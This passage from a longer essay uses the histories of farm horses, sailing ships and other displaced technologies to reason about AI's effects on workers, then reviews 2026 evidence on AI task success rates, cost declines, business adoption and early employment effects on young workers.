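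Olmstead and Rhode explain the difference by treating the tractor's spread as a problem of replacing capital. A horse is a durable asset, like a truck, and a breeder deciding whether to raise another one compares two numbers:

price of a grown horse ÷ cost of raising a colt

Economists use a similar ratio, called Tobin's q, for factories and machines. Suppose that raising a colt costs $100 and a grown horse sells for $80. The breeder loses $20 on every colt and stops breeding. But a farmer who already owns a horse has no reason to get rid of it while its work is worth more than its feed and care, because the money spent raising it is already gone. Breeding therefore collapses years before the use of horses does. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10% fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts relative to the herd by about 7 to 9%.

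Breeders reacted quickly. Registrations of stallions and male donkeys for breeding peaked around 1915 in six major states, and by the mid-1920s were typically less than a third of their level a decade earlier. The USDA warned in 1931 that farmers were raising only half of the 1.3 million colts a year needed to maintain the herd. The average age of farm horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

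Tractors made up most of the pulling capacity that farmers added in the mid-1920s. Horses made up only 15 to 30% of it, although they still supplied most of the capacity in use. This decisive shift in new capacity came about a decade before tractors provided more power than animals, and almost thirty years before tractors outnumbered them.

An occupation can look secure for the same reason. One with 100,000 workers and forty-year careers needs about 2,500 new people a year. If employers stop hiring beginners altogether, 87,500 workers will still be there five years later, with more experience on average than before. Their training is already paid for, so they can be worth employing long after it stops making sense to train anyone new. (In a single company with high turnover, such as Klarna, the change shows up sooner.) The hiring and pay of beginners are therefore a better early indicator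 than total employment.

Colt numbers can also mislead. They recovered from under half a million in 1932 to about 800,000 in 1938, after the Depression had cut farm wages and slowed tractor sales, but the horse's decline was not over. Similarly, one bad year of graduate hiring might not mean that a profession is finished.

Prices also fell before the number of working animals did. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices had already fallen by half since 1920. Northern farms and cities needed fewer horses, and the surplus lowered prices everywhere. Tractor dealers in California even shipped trade-in horses to the South. Cheap animals gave southern farmers another reason to put off buying tractors. Small Farmer's Journal's *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South* quotes the South's leading farm journal, which doubted that draft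 animals would vanish "at the order of any mere inventor or manufacturer of lifeless machines." They lasted longer there than in the Corn Belt, but at a much lower price. Workers in a field that AI has barely entered could likewise lose bargaining power if people displaced from other fields compete for their jobs.

### How far the comparison with people holds

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, made the horse a standard example in arguments about automation. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people would lose their importance in production as horses had in farming. The reason, given in a passage that Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, is that a machine can in principle replace any worker who performs a task "by following specific instructions". In the 1980s a great deal of work could not be reduced to such instructions,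 so it was left to people. AI can now do some of that work because it can learn from examples.

Leontief's *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) also uses horses to show how productivity figures can mislead. If tractors gradually replace horses while the harvest stays the same, the harvest per remaining horse rises every year and is highest when only one horse is left. Klarna's rising revenue per employee is the same kind of statistic, so it can't show by itself that the remaining employees have become harder to replace.

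Albrecht's main objection to the comparison is that horses had essentially one job, while people can move to others. The tractor is a good test because it displaced people too. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it had replaced about 23 million animals and cut farms' labor needs by the equivalent of 1.7 million workers. According to White, many of the people who left farming found work in factories and services. Some of their new jobs required retraining, which horses couldn't do, and a tractor could do almost none of them. Whether people displaced by AI can also move to other work depends on how many kinds of work AI can do. If it can also do the jobs they would move to, retraining will gain them less time.

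Unlike horses, people also buy one another's services, which helps protect demand for their labor. When tractors made food cheaper, people had more money left for other goods and services, many of which took human labor to produce. Albrecht argues that labor demand can disappear only if none of this saved money reaches anything with a person in its supply chain, and he calculates a minimum for labor's share of income on that basis. But some demand for human work does not guarantee workers bargaining power, especially if far more people can do the remaining jobs than there are openings.

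Horses owned nothing and couldn't quit or bargain, and whatever their work was worth went to their owners. Because they never had leverage, even in the centuries when they were indispensable, we can't learn from their history whether being needed provides it. People with savings, a pension or shares in AI companies can turn down a bad offer and may even gain from automation. They have a good outside option even if nobody needs their work, unlike people who live on wages alone.

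When horse prices fell, breeders raised fewer colts, which eventually limited the surplus of horses. The human case is worse in this respect, because parents don't have fewer children when AI improves. Fewer people may train for a shrinking occupation, but those who don't will look for work elsewhere, so weaker demand for labor across the whole economy would tend to lower wages or raise unemployment.

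Horses eventually made a modest comeback. Olmstead and Rhode cite a 1999 survey that found 5.3 million horses and similar animals in the United States. That was about a fifth of the number in 1920, and almost all of them were kept for recreation. People may likewise keep paying for human company or performance after machines can do the practical work.

Leontief did not think that people had to share the horse's fate. He wrote that "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and added that in a democracy they can vote. Horses had to rely on the Horse Association of America, which blamed the tractor for the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s but failed to stop its spread. Leontief thought that accepting lower wages would only delay labor-saving machines. He wanted a shorter working week instead, with government support to keep family incomes rising. The average week in American manufacturing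 had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but the normal week was still 41.8 hours in 1977, and he no longer expected the market to shorten it.

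## How did sailing ships and other old technologies stay in use?

Robert Fulton first ran a steamboat on the Hudson River in 1807, but sailing ships were still carrying cargo across oceans a century later. *The Collier Problem* (Woods, 2024) dates the final turn against sail on most routes to between 1910 and 1915. For decades, steamships could not have made long voyages without the coal that sailing ships carried for them. Tractors never depended on horses in this way, so sail is a better case for asking whether an old technology gains anything when its replacement can't do without it.

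### Why sail stayed cheaper on long voyages

Sailing ships used free wind, while a steamship's owner had to buy coal and give up cargo space to store it. The longer the voyage, the more space the coal took. A steamer built in 1855 needed about 40% of its cargo space for coal to cross the Atlantic, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890*, so the trip lost money. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) puts a typical early ocean steamer's consumption at five pounds of coal per horsepower per hour. At that rate, a 1,000-horsepower engine burned about 54 tons a day.

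Steamship owners paid for coal and got speed in return. *From Sail to Steam* (Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau, 2025) uses records of nearly 70,000 voyages into Barcelona between 1795 and 1915 to estimate that steam cut travel times by 61 to 70%. The 70% figure may be too high, because owners may have put steamers on the routes where speed was most profitable. The 61% figure corrects for this by using the fact that better engines brought steamers to longer routes regardless of the state of trade there. Crew wages and the cost of the ship added up by the day, so a ship that arrived sooner could spread them over more cargo. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues calculate that steam would have cost more than twice as much without its speed.

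Steam's extra speed was worth the cost of coal only on shorter voyages. Woods estimates that the *break-even distance*, the length of voyage at which sail and steam cost the same, grew about 3% a year, from 2,500 nautical miles in 1850 to 8,600 in 1890. The growth probably wasn't that steady. Kaukiainen (2004) reports in *Coal and Canvas* that in 1865 the longest route on which steam could compete was still the Mediterranean fruit trade, about 3,000 miles. Owners switched to steam on the Atlantic in the 1860s, on routes to South Asia in the 1870s, and on routes to Singapore and Hong Kong by the 1890s. Sailing ships stayed in use on voyages to Australia and the west coast of South America, often carrying cheap, bulky goods such as grain, nitrates and guano, for which a few extra weeks at sea hardly mattered.

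On long voyages, steamers lost cargo space to the coal they had to carry. The voyage from New York around Cape Horn to Coronel, a coal port in Chile, covered 8,141 miles and took 1,400 tons of coal, which by Woods's arithmetic would have filled 64% of the cargo space of an average American steamer in 1900. The Panama Canal opened in 1914 and cut the distance to 4,821 miles, which removed much of sail's advantage on that route even without better steam engines.

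Even where sail was cheaper, the difference may have been small. Kaukiainen cites estimates by the economic historian C. Knick Harley of steamers' running costs in the early 1870s, per million tons of cargo carried one mile: £100 on a 1,000-mile voyage, £111 on 5,000 miles and £114 on 10,000. If sail had cost £112 at every distance, a figure chosen only for illustration, steam would have been cheaper up to about 6,700 miles. A 2% fall in steam's costs would have made it cheaper at 10,000 miles too.

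Real sailing costs varied by route and were also falling, which is partly why the shift away from sail took decades. But the number of routes an old technology keeps is a poor measure of its cost advantage on them. Likewise, the number of tasks that people still do more cheaply than AI doesn't measure their advantage on each task, which may be large on some and small enough on others for a single cut in AI prices to erase.

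### The sailing ships that carried coal for steamers

A steamer could go beyond its range by refueling on the way, and by the late nineteenth century there were coaling stations along the world's main sea routes. Few stations were near a coal mine, so most needed coal delivered, and early steamers burned too much of it to deliver it themselves.

Suppose a steamer can hold 2,000 tons of coal, including its own fuel, and goes 5.8 miles on a ton, the rate Woods derives from the Coronel voyage. If a station is 4,000 miles from the mine, the steamer burns about 1,380 tons on the round trip and delivers the other 620. With an engine half as efficient, it would need 2,760 tons for the round trip, more than it can hold. A sailing ship could deliver its whole load.

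Woods proposes the name "collier problem", after the ships that carry coal, for any case in which a new technology cannot keep running without the one it is supposed to replace. The term doesn't cover cases where the new technology needs the old one only to get started, as when people made the first light bulbs by candlelight. Historians sometimes repeat that P&O, a British shipping line, needed 170 sailing colliers to supply 50 steamships, though Woods notes that nobody gives a source for the figure.

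To find out how common such ships were, Woods used Lloyd's Register's published lists of lost ships and their cargoes. Of the 1,813 sailing vessels listed for 1900 to 1904 with a recorded cargo (or ballast, if they were sailing empty), 24.6% were carrying coal. By tonnage, coal's share in 1900 was 30.6%, well ahead of timber, the next largest. Many of the coal ships were heading for ports with coaling stations. The ones wrecked on the way to Valparaíso in 1890 could have carried 28% of that port's yearly coal imports. Steamers lost with coal in 1900, by contrast, were mostly on runs of under 1,000 miles.

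A sample of lost ships may overstate how many ships carried coal, because coal was a dangerous cargo. It could give off explosive gas or catch fire by itself, and Lloyd's Register Foundation notes that in the second half of the nineteenth century, coal ships accounted for many more losses than ships with any other cargo. That might only mean that a lot of ships carried coal. But if coal ships were twice as likely to be lost as others, then 24.6% of the losses would correspond to only about 14% of the fleet. The lists also don't record who bought the coal, and some of it must have gone to households and factories. They are good evidence that sailing ships were still supplying steamers around 1900, but not of how much of the steamers' coal came by sail.

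The owners of sailing colliers seem to have earned very little from being indispensable. Woods explains the colliers' long survival by their low freight rates, but suppliers with bargaining power would be expected to charge high ones. Steamship lines needed sailing colliers but could do without any particular one. The figures for 1914 in Shipping Wonders of the World add up to nearly 5,000 sailing vessels of more than 100 tons in eight countries, and the French firm Bordes, one of the biggest owners, had 45 large ships.

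Coaling stations also held stockpiles, so a steamer could refuel on schedule even if the next coal delivery was weeks late. A shipowner who held back a delivery to get a better price would not have stopped any steamers for some time. Steam shipping depended on sailing ships, but no single owner controlled a chokepoint, and owners scattered across many countries would have found it hard to create one by acting together.

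Demand for sailing ships to carry coal also grew for a while as steamships improved. More efficient steamers attracted more trade, which required more coal at the same distant coaling stations. A shipowner in 1880 could easily have thought this demand would last. Then steel hulls and better engines made it practical for steamers to carry coal over longer distances, and ships began to switch to oil, which ended the need for most coaling stations. German submarines sank many of the remaining sailing ships. *Shipping Wonders of the World* says that nobody had foreseen how quickly sail would disappear.

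People who prepare training data for AI systems or repair data centers may be in a similar position. Demand for their work could grow along with AI for years and then fall once machines can do that work too.

### Racing and retreating

Adner and Snow (2010), in *Old technology responses to new technology threats*, write that a firm with an old technology can race, by improving it enough to fight off the new one, or retreat to the uses where the old one still has an advantage. They argue that retreat can be a sensible choice rather than a failure of management, because a new technology reveals differences among customers that hardly mattered before. When a pager was the only way to reach a doctor in a hurry, it didn't matter which users would still want one once they had an alternative. After cell phones arrived, hospitals still wanted pagers. Klein (2009), in *Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies*,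 explains that a pager's low-powered signal works better around complex medical equipment and interferes with it less.

Racing is better known, under the name "sailing ship effect". The claim is that sailing ships improved so much in the nineteenth century because steam threatened them. Filatrella and De Liso (2019), in *Predicting one type of technological motion?*, model such a race between two firms that spend money on research to improve their products. Each technology has a maximum performance, *M*, and progress gets harder as its current performance, *P*, approaches it:

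improvement = research spending × constant × exp(−M / (M − P))

A dollar spent on a technology at 90% of its maximum buys about one eight-thousandth of the improvement that it buys near zero. The new technology usually has the higher maximum. In the main illustration, the new technology still overtakes the old one, but racing delays this, and customers get better products in the meantime.

Historians and economists disagree about how often this happens and whether it happened to sailing ships. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two supposedly classic cases of the effect, found it in neither, and concluded that it is probably rare if it occurs at all. Mendonça (2013), in *The "sailing ship effect"*, studied the case that gave the effect its name and found that merchant sailing ships modernized before steam was an effective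 competitor, so the threat from steam couldn't have been the cause. But De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the "sailing-ship effect" misnamed?*, ran a new statistical analysis and did find the effect.

The break-even distance suggests one reason it is hard to tell whether the threat from steam led to improvements in sailing ships. Steam could compete on a 1,000-mile route decades before it could on a 10,000-mile route, so the threat had no single starting date. The effect may be real in some industries. *The hybrid dilemma* (2025), which compares scenarios for combustion, hybrid and electric cars, finds that combustion engines develop further when high oil prices favor electric cars. But this is not a general law, and an old technology may not improve when it is threatened.

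Some of the apparent improvement may also be an illusion. Rita McGrath, who writes about business strategy, describes Snow's finding that the markets where an old technology performs worst are the first to abandon it, which raises its average performance in the rest. Suppose half of a sailing fleet averages 3 knots on coastal routes and the other half averages 7 knots on the open ocean, so the fleet averages 5. When steamers take over the coastal routes, the sailing fleet's average rises to 7, though no ship has become faster. Average pay in an occupation can rise in the same way if the lowest-paid people leave it. Old technologies can also really improve by borrowing from new ones, as a hybrid car borrows an electric motor. Workers who use AI to do their own jobs better are racing in this sense, and it will keep them ahead only while a person with AI does better than AI alone.

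The time a new technology takes to replace an old one varies widely. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (2016), Adner and Rahul Kapoor studied ten generations of semiconductor lithography, the equipment that uses light to print circuits onto chips. Some generations replaced their predecessors much faster than others.

They explain the differences in replacement speed by the other products the equipment needs. A new machine is of little use until suppliers can provide the right light-sensitive coatings and masks, which carry the pattern of the circuit. Better masks and coatings can also extend the life of the old machine. Replacement was fastest when the new machine worked with existing products and the old one had little room to improve. It was slowest when the new machine needed new supporting products and the old one could still improve a lot. In the early 2000s, for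 example, chipmakers abandoned a planned move to light of a shorter wavelength after engineers found that putting water between the lens and the chip let the existing wavelength print finer patterns.

For AI, company records, approval rules and insurance may play the same role as the masks and coatings. If so, a model that clearly outperforms people at a task could still take years to replace them, and its performance alone would not be enough to predict how long.

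### How much was left, and at what price

An old technology can stay in use for quite different reasons, and the reason affects what its owners can charge.

| Why people kept using it | Example | How much use remained | Owners' power to raise prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was cheaper or better in some uses | Sailing ships on long routes | A lot at first, then less as the break-even distance grew | Limited by what a steamer would charge |
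| Its replacement depended on it | Sailing colliers | A lot, and for a time more each year | Little, with many owners and large stockpiles |
| Its owners had already paid for it | Old lumber schooners | A lot at first, until the ships wore out | Almost none |
| Some buyers simply liked it | Mechanical watches | Few watches, at high prices | Considerable for the best-known makers |

Pagers belong in the top row. A hospital would pay more for one than other customers would, but only up to the price at which switching to phones became the better deal. Sailing ships' rates were limited by a steamer's rate for the same voyage, and competition among sailing ships could push their rates well below that.

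An old trade-journal article on the website Maritime History of the Great Lakes describes the lumber schooners of the Pacific coast. A typical schooner made six trips a year from Puget Sound to San Pedro, California, carrying a million feet of lumber each time. At the normal rate of $6 to $6.50 per thousand feet, it would have earned $36,000 to $39,000 a year. At $4.25, the rate when the article appeared, it earned $25,500, which didn't cover its full costs. Owners kept their schooners running by doing less maintenance, carrying little or no insurance and accepting a poor return on their investment.

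A slump rather than steam may have been to blame for the low rates, but either way the ship was already built, so it made sense to sail it for any rate that covered the crew and supplies. No one would have built a new schooner to earn so little. Farmers kept their grown horses for the same reason, and someone with an old skill and a mortgage may also keep working for pay too low to attract beginners.

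Mechanical watches did much better. Quartz watches, which keep better time, went on sale in 1969, and by 1983 people thought the mechanical watch was dead. By 2008 the Swiss mechanical watch industry had become the world's leading exporter of watches by value. It could charge high prices because its customers did not regard a more accurate watch as a substitute. Some buyers may likewise not regard AI's work as a substitute for work done by people. But a market like this can be very profitable and still employ few people, and the profits may go mainly to the owners of famous brands.

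### Why the survivors are a misleading sample

Pagers, fountain pens, vinyl records and mechanical watches are standard examples because they lasted. Hardly anyone writes about old technologies that found no niche, so the examples show that an old technology can survive by retreating to one, but not how often this happens. Woods mentions that telephones replaced the telegraph without depending on it to work. There may be many such replacements for every collier problem, where the new technology depends on the old one.

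To estimate that, one would have to choose cases before knowing how they turned out, for instance by taking every technology that faced a serious rival in one industry. The lithography study comes closest, because it follows successive generations of equipment in a single industry.

Histories of innovation often have the opposite bias because they tend to start from technologies that succeeded, as Griliches did with hybrid corn, and leave out the challengers that never displaced anything. A reader who relied only on these histories would expect old technologies to disappear more reliably than they do.

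A niche can also look much better to an observer who sees only the workers who remain and not those who had to leave. Suppose an occupation shrinks from 100,000 people to 2,000, who now earn twice as much each. A reporter who visits them will find a thriving craft, even though 98,000 people have left and total pay in the occupation has fallen by 96%.

The 2,000 also might not have any leverage outside their own market. If every maker of mechanical watches stopped work, collectors would be upset, but people would still have other ways to tell the time. A company that cut off a hospital's pagers would cause more trouble, at least until the hospital had another way to reach its doctors.

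## Where does AI still fall short of human workers, and how fast is that changing?

Hospitals kept buying pagers because cell phones were worse at one job and stayed worse for years. Whether workers can likewise move to tasks that AI does badly today depends on how long it stays bad at them. Several groups that measured this in 2026 agree that AI is improving quickly, but disagree on whether it masters one set of tasks after another or gets better at nearly everything at once.

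### Waves or a tide

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two patterns of AI progress. In a crashing wave, AI goes from almost always failing at some tasks to almost always succeeding, while other tasks stay out of its reach. In a rising tide, its success rate climbs gradually on most tasks together. Workers get less warning of a crashing wave, but they have more other work to move to than they would in a rising tide.

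To find out which is happening, they started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what people do in each occupation. They had GPT-4 identify the tasks where a language model might cut a worker's time by at least 10%, which were 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A grade of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 grades.

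Across all models, 60% of answers were usable without edits. The table gives the success rates that the fitted curves imply for tasks of different lengths.

| Time a person needs | Usable without edits | At least as good as an average worker's | Better than an average worker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 57% | 32% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 53% | 29% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 47% | 25% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 42% | 23% |

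AI does only slightly worse on longer tasks. Its success rate ranges from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. Newer models were better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length, and by broadly similar amounts across most types of work. For the best models of each period, success on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88 to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030.

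This pattern fits a tide, though the test removed some of what makes long tasks long. Each example was about 150 words, contained all the information needed to solve it, and required an answer of at most 700 words. People who say a task takes a week may be counting the days spent finding figures and chasing colleagues for them, but the prompt already supplied those figures.

AI did much worse on complete projects at about the same time. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues gave AI agents 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a person more than 11.5 hours. The best agent delivered acceptable work on 2.5% of them, whereas the curve behind the table predicts 56% for a text task of that length. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the 2.5% doesn't show what they can do now. It suggests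 that much of the difficulty in 2025 came from opening files, using specialized software and putting the pieces together, none of which the graded answers required.

### The view from software

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

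METR's tasks look much more like waves, with success falling faster as tasks get longer. When Mertens and colleagues reanalyzed METR's early data, they found that making a task ten times longer cut a 50% chance of success to about 25%, compared with 43% in their own data. Dropping METR's very short tasks hardly changed the slope. Errors in people's estimates of task length could flatten a curve, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to close the gap. The difference probably comes from the type of work, since most of METR's tasks involve software or research with a definite right answer, where one early mistake can ruin everything after it, while a slightly clumsy paragraph in a training manual doesn't ruin the next one.

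The slopes also make doubling times hard to compare. In the graded answers, the length of task that AI could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's 3.6. Yet a year of that progress would raise a 50% success rate to only about 59%, while a year at METR's pace would raise it to about 75%, assuming the early slope still holds. When the curve is nearly flat, a small rise in success rates greatly increases the length of task that AI can do at a given rate. The change in the success rate matters more to workers than the doubling time.

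The time horizon is also less exact than it appears. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In January, METR (2026) disclosed that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest.

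AI's gains may not extend to work that a computer can't grade. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train a model by trial and error because a program can check each attempt. To test judgment, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

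### What happens inside an AI company

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how AI agents perform on the company's own research. Its employees probably use agents as skillfully as anyone, and they face few of the usual obstacles to adoption. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Both kinds of task belong to the same profession in the same company, so AI's performance remains uneven even when an employer is willing to use it for everything.

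Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares this internal data with METR's chart. By his figures, AI completes 80% of tasks that are about 12 minutes long in OpenAI's internal data and about 9 minutes long in Google's. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the gap may come from employees giving agents impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses, but it would take a lot of such tasks to account for a factor of 33.

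OpenAI's figures allow a rough check on the argument about waves and tides. If agents succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, the slope in the graded answers would predict about 74% success at three hours, and METR's early slope would predict about 53%. The agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of roughly that length. Success on research and software work inside the company therefore falls with task length at a rate similar to that in METR's tests, though the agents do far worse on the company's work overall.

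### Why a 13-fold fall in price is not a 13-fold fall in cost

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In the formula for how long variety delays automation, AI takes 2.56 × *s* / *g* years to go from 10% to 90% of tasks, where *s* is the spread in how much improvement the tasks need. A 13-fold yearly fall makes *g* about 2.56, so this takes about *s* years. The table below keeps the earlier assumption that *s* is 2.3.

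| Benchmark price | Yearly fall | From 10% to 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Just after a model first reaches the score | 75-fold | 1.4 years |
| Mathematics | 16- to 19-fold | 2.0 to 2.1 years |
| All five benchmarks | 13-fold | 2.3 years |
| Game-based puzzles | 7- to 10-fold | 2.6 to 3.0 years |
| Two years after a model first reaches the score | 4.7-fold | 3.8 years |

These delays are all too short to protect a career. If tasks differ much more than assumed, so that a task one standard deviation above the mean needs a thousand times as much improvement as the average task, the 2.3 years become 6.9. None of the studies here measures *s*.

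But *g* in the formula is the rate at which the cost of acceptable work falls, and Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. (One of their readers, Nils Lehr, added that AI companies are selling at a loss, so some of the fall may be a subsidy from investors.) In the model of Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, a firm compares a worker's wage with two costs:

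cost of an AI result = computing needed × its price + hours of human review and correction × wage

Suppose a task takes a person an hour, checking AI's answer takes 12 minutes, and the person redoes every answer that fails. At a 60% success rate, the firm pays for 12 minutes of checking and, on average, 24 minutes of redoing, which is 36 minutes of work even if the computing is free. At 70%, the total is 30 minutes. The best models took about 15 months to go from 60% to 70% on tasks lasting an hour and a half, so the human part of the cost fell by about 14% a year, while the benchmark price fell by 92% a year. Using 14% instead of 92% in the formula changes the result from 2.3 years to 40.

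Forty years is surely too long, because success rates keep rising and a firm that trusts its AI may check only a sample of its answers. But the example still shows that once computing costs almost nothing, further savings have to come from more reliable answers or quicker checks. If checking an answer takes as long as doing the task, AI saves no money even when the computing is free.

An employer's AI bill can rise even as the price of last year's performance falls sharply, because people who find AI useful tend to buy the newest model and give it more to do. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's researchers run up charges of as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. At that rate, 250 working days would cost $5.75 million, more than almost any employee costs.

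### How many firms use it

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said in September 2023 that they had used it to produce goods or services, and about 10% did by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. The new wording caused that increase, so the two series can't be read as one trend.

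Under the new wording, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If the odds that a business uses AI keep growing at that rate, half of American businesses will use it by about the end of 2028 and 90% by 2033. That is a fairly ordinary S-curve, since many of the industrial innovations that Mansfield studied took about as long to spread.

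AI use is much more common at large firms than at small ones. In October, the average over six surveys was 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Because large firms employ so many people, the share of firms using AI understates the share of workers whose employer uses it. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* cites a Census estimate that the 18% of firms using AI last winter accounted for 32% of employment.

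Other sources give much higher numbers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September, though the data appear to come from customers of Ramp, a payments company, who may be keener on new software than most. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% of their firms were using AI. The survey also suggests that a firm can count as using AI without using it much, since the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. In the terms Gross applied to tractors, these surveys measure AI's scale but reveal little about its scope, because they count a bakery that asks a chatbot to word its menu the same way as an insurer that has handed its claims over to AI.

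### What has happened to jobs

In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of employers said that AI had not changed how many people they employ, while 2.3% said it had increased the number and 2.0% said it had reduced it. Small and large firms gave similar answers. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a gain of 0.5%.

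Payroll records are consistent with those answers, but they can't rule out an effect. Esposito and Zhang found no relation between an industry's exposure to language models and the jobs it created or lost through the first quarter of 2026. Their model also predicts little change if AI's gains are spread over seven years. Paid hours would fall by about a quarter of a percent, which would be very hard to detect, and later recover. If the gains arrived all at once, paid hours would fall by 4.6%.

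They also argue that job losses show up in the statistics before new jobs do, because existing firms cut back promptly while new firms take years to grow. In the computer era, industries one standard deviation more exposed to automation had lost about 5% of their 1978 employment at existing firms by 1982. New firms had made up less than 1%. By 1998 they seem to have made up more than half of a larger loss, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. (Both economists work at micro1, which recruits people to train AI models and so has an interest in the idea that AI creates work.)

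The clearest sign of displacement is among beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Such a change can go unseen in total employment for years, as it did in the number of working horses.

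AI may not be the whole cause of the decline. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped, interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive. These would all affect young programmers first. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors partly addressed this by comparing occupations within the same firm in the same month, which cancels out troubles that affect the whole firm equally. They also found that the decline remained when they left out technology firms. But the comparison can't remove a shock that affects only some occupations within a firm. The timing is also hard to explain by AI alone, because the decline began soon after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had put AI to serious use.

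How AI's abilities are distributed within a job also seems to matter. If AI can do 40% of the work in each of a job's ten tasks, the job's average exposure to AI is 40%. The average is the same if AI can do all of four tasks and none of the other six, but only then can the worker hand over four tasks completely and spend the time on the rest. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested this with data on American firms from 2010 to 2023. Where AI could do most of a role's tasks, the role's share of its firm's employment fell by about 14%. At the same average exposure, demand for workers held up better when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. Firms that used AI also grew, which offset much of the loss, so the overall effect on employment was small.

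Most of that period came before modern language models, and the protection the study found may be fading. Concentrated exposure helps workers because AI still can't do some of their tasks. If AI improves at nearly all text-based tasks together, jobs made up entirely of those tasks will resemble the first example more than the second. Jobs that mix desk work with physical work would keep the advantage longer.

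Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, used patents and census records to measure how exposed occupations have been to new technology over nearly two centuries. During the twentieth century, technology consistently raised demand for occupations that required more education and paid more. Their model predicts that AI will do the reverse, so the workers who had the most bargaining power after earlier waves of automation may lose it.

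### Which differences are likely to last

Self-contained text tasks differ little in how hard they are for AI, and the differences are probably shrinking. Someone who moves from marketing to bookkeeping to get away from AI will find it nearly as good at the new job and improving about as fast. The gap in AI's performance between work that a computer can check and work that it can't has lasted longer, but METR's ratings of evaluation design suggest that AI is also improving at work that a computer can't check.

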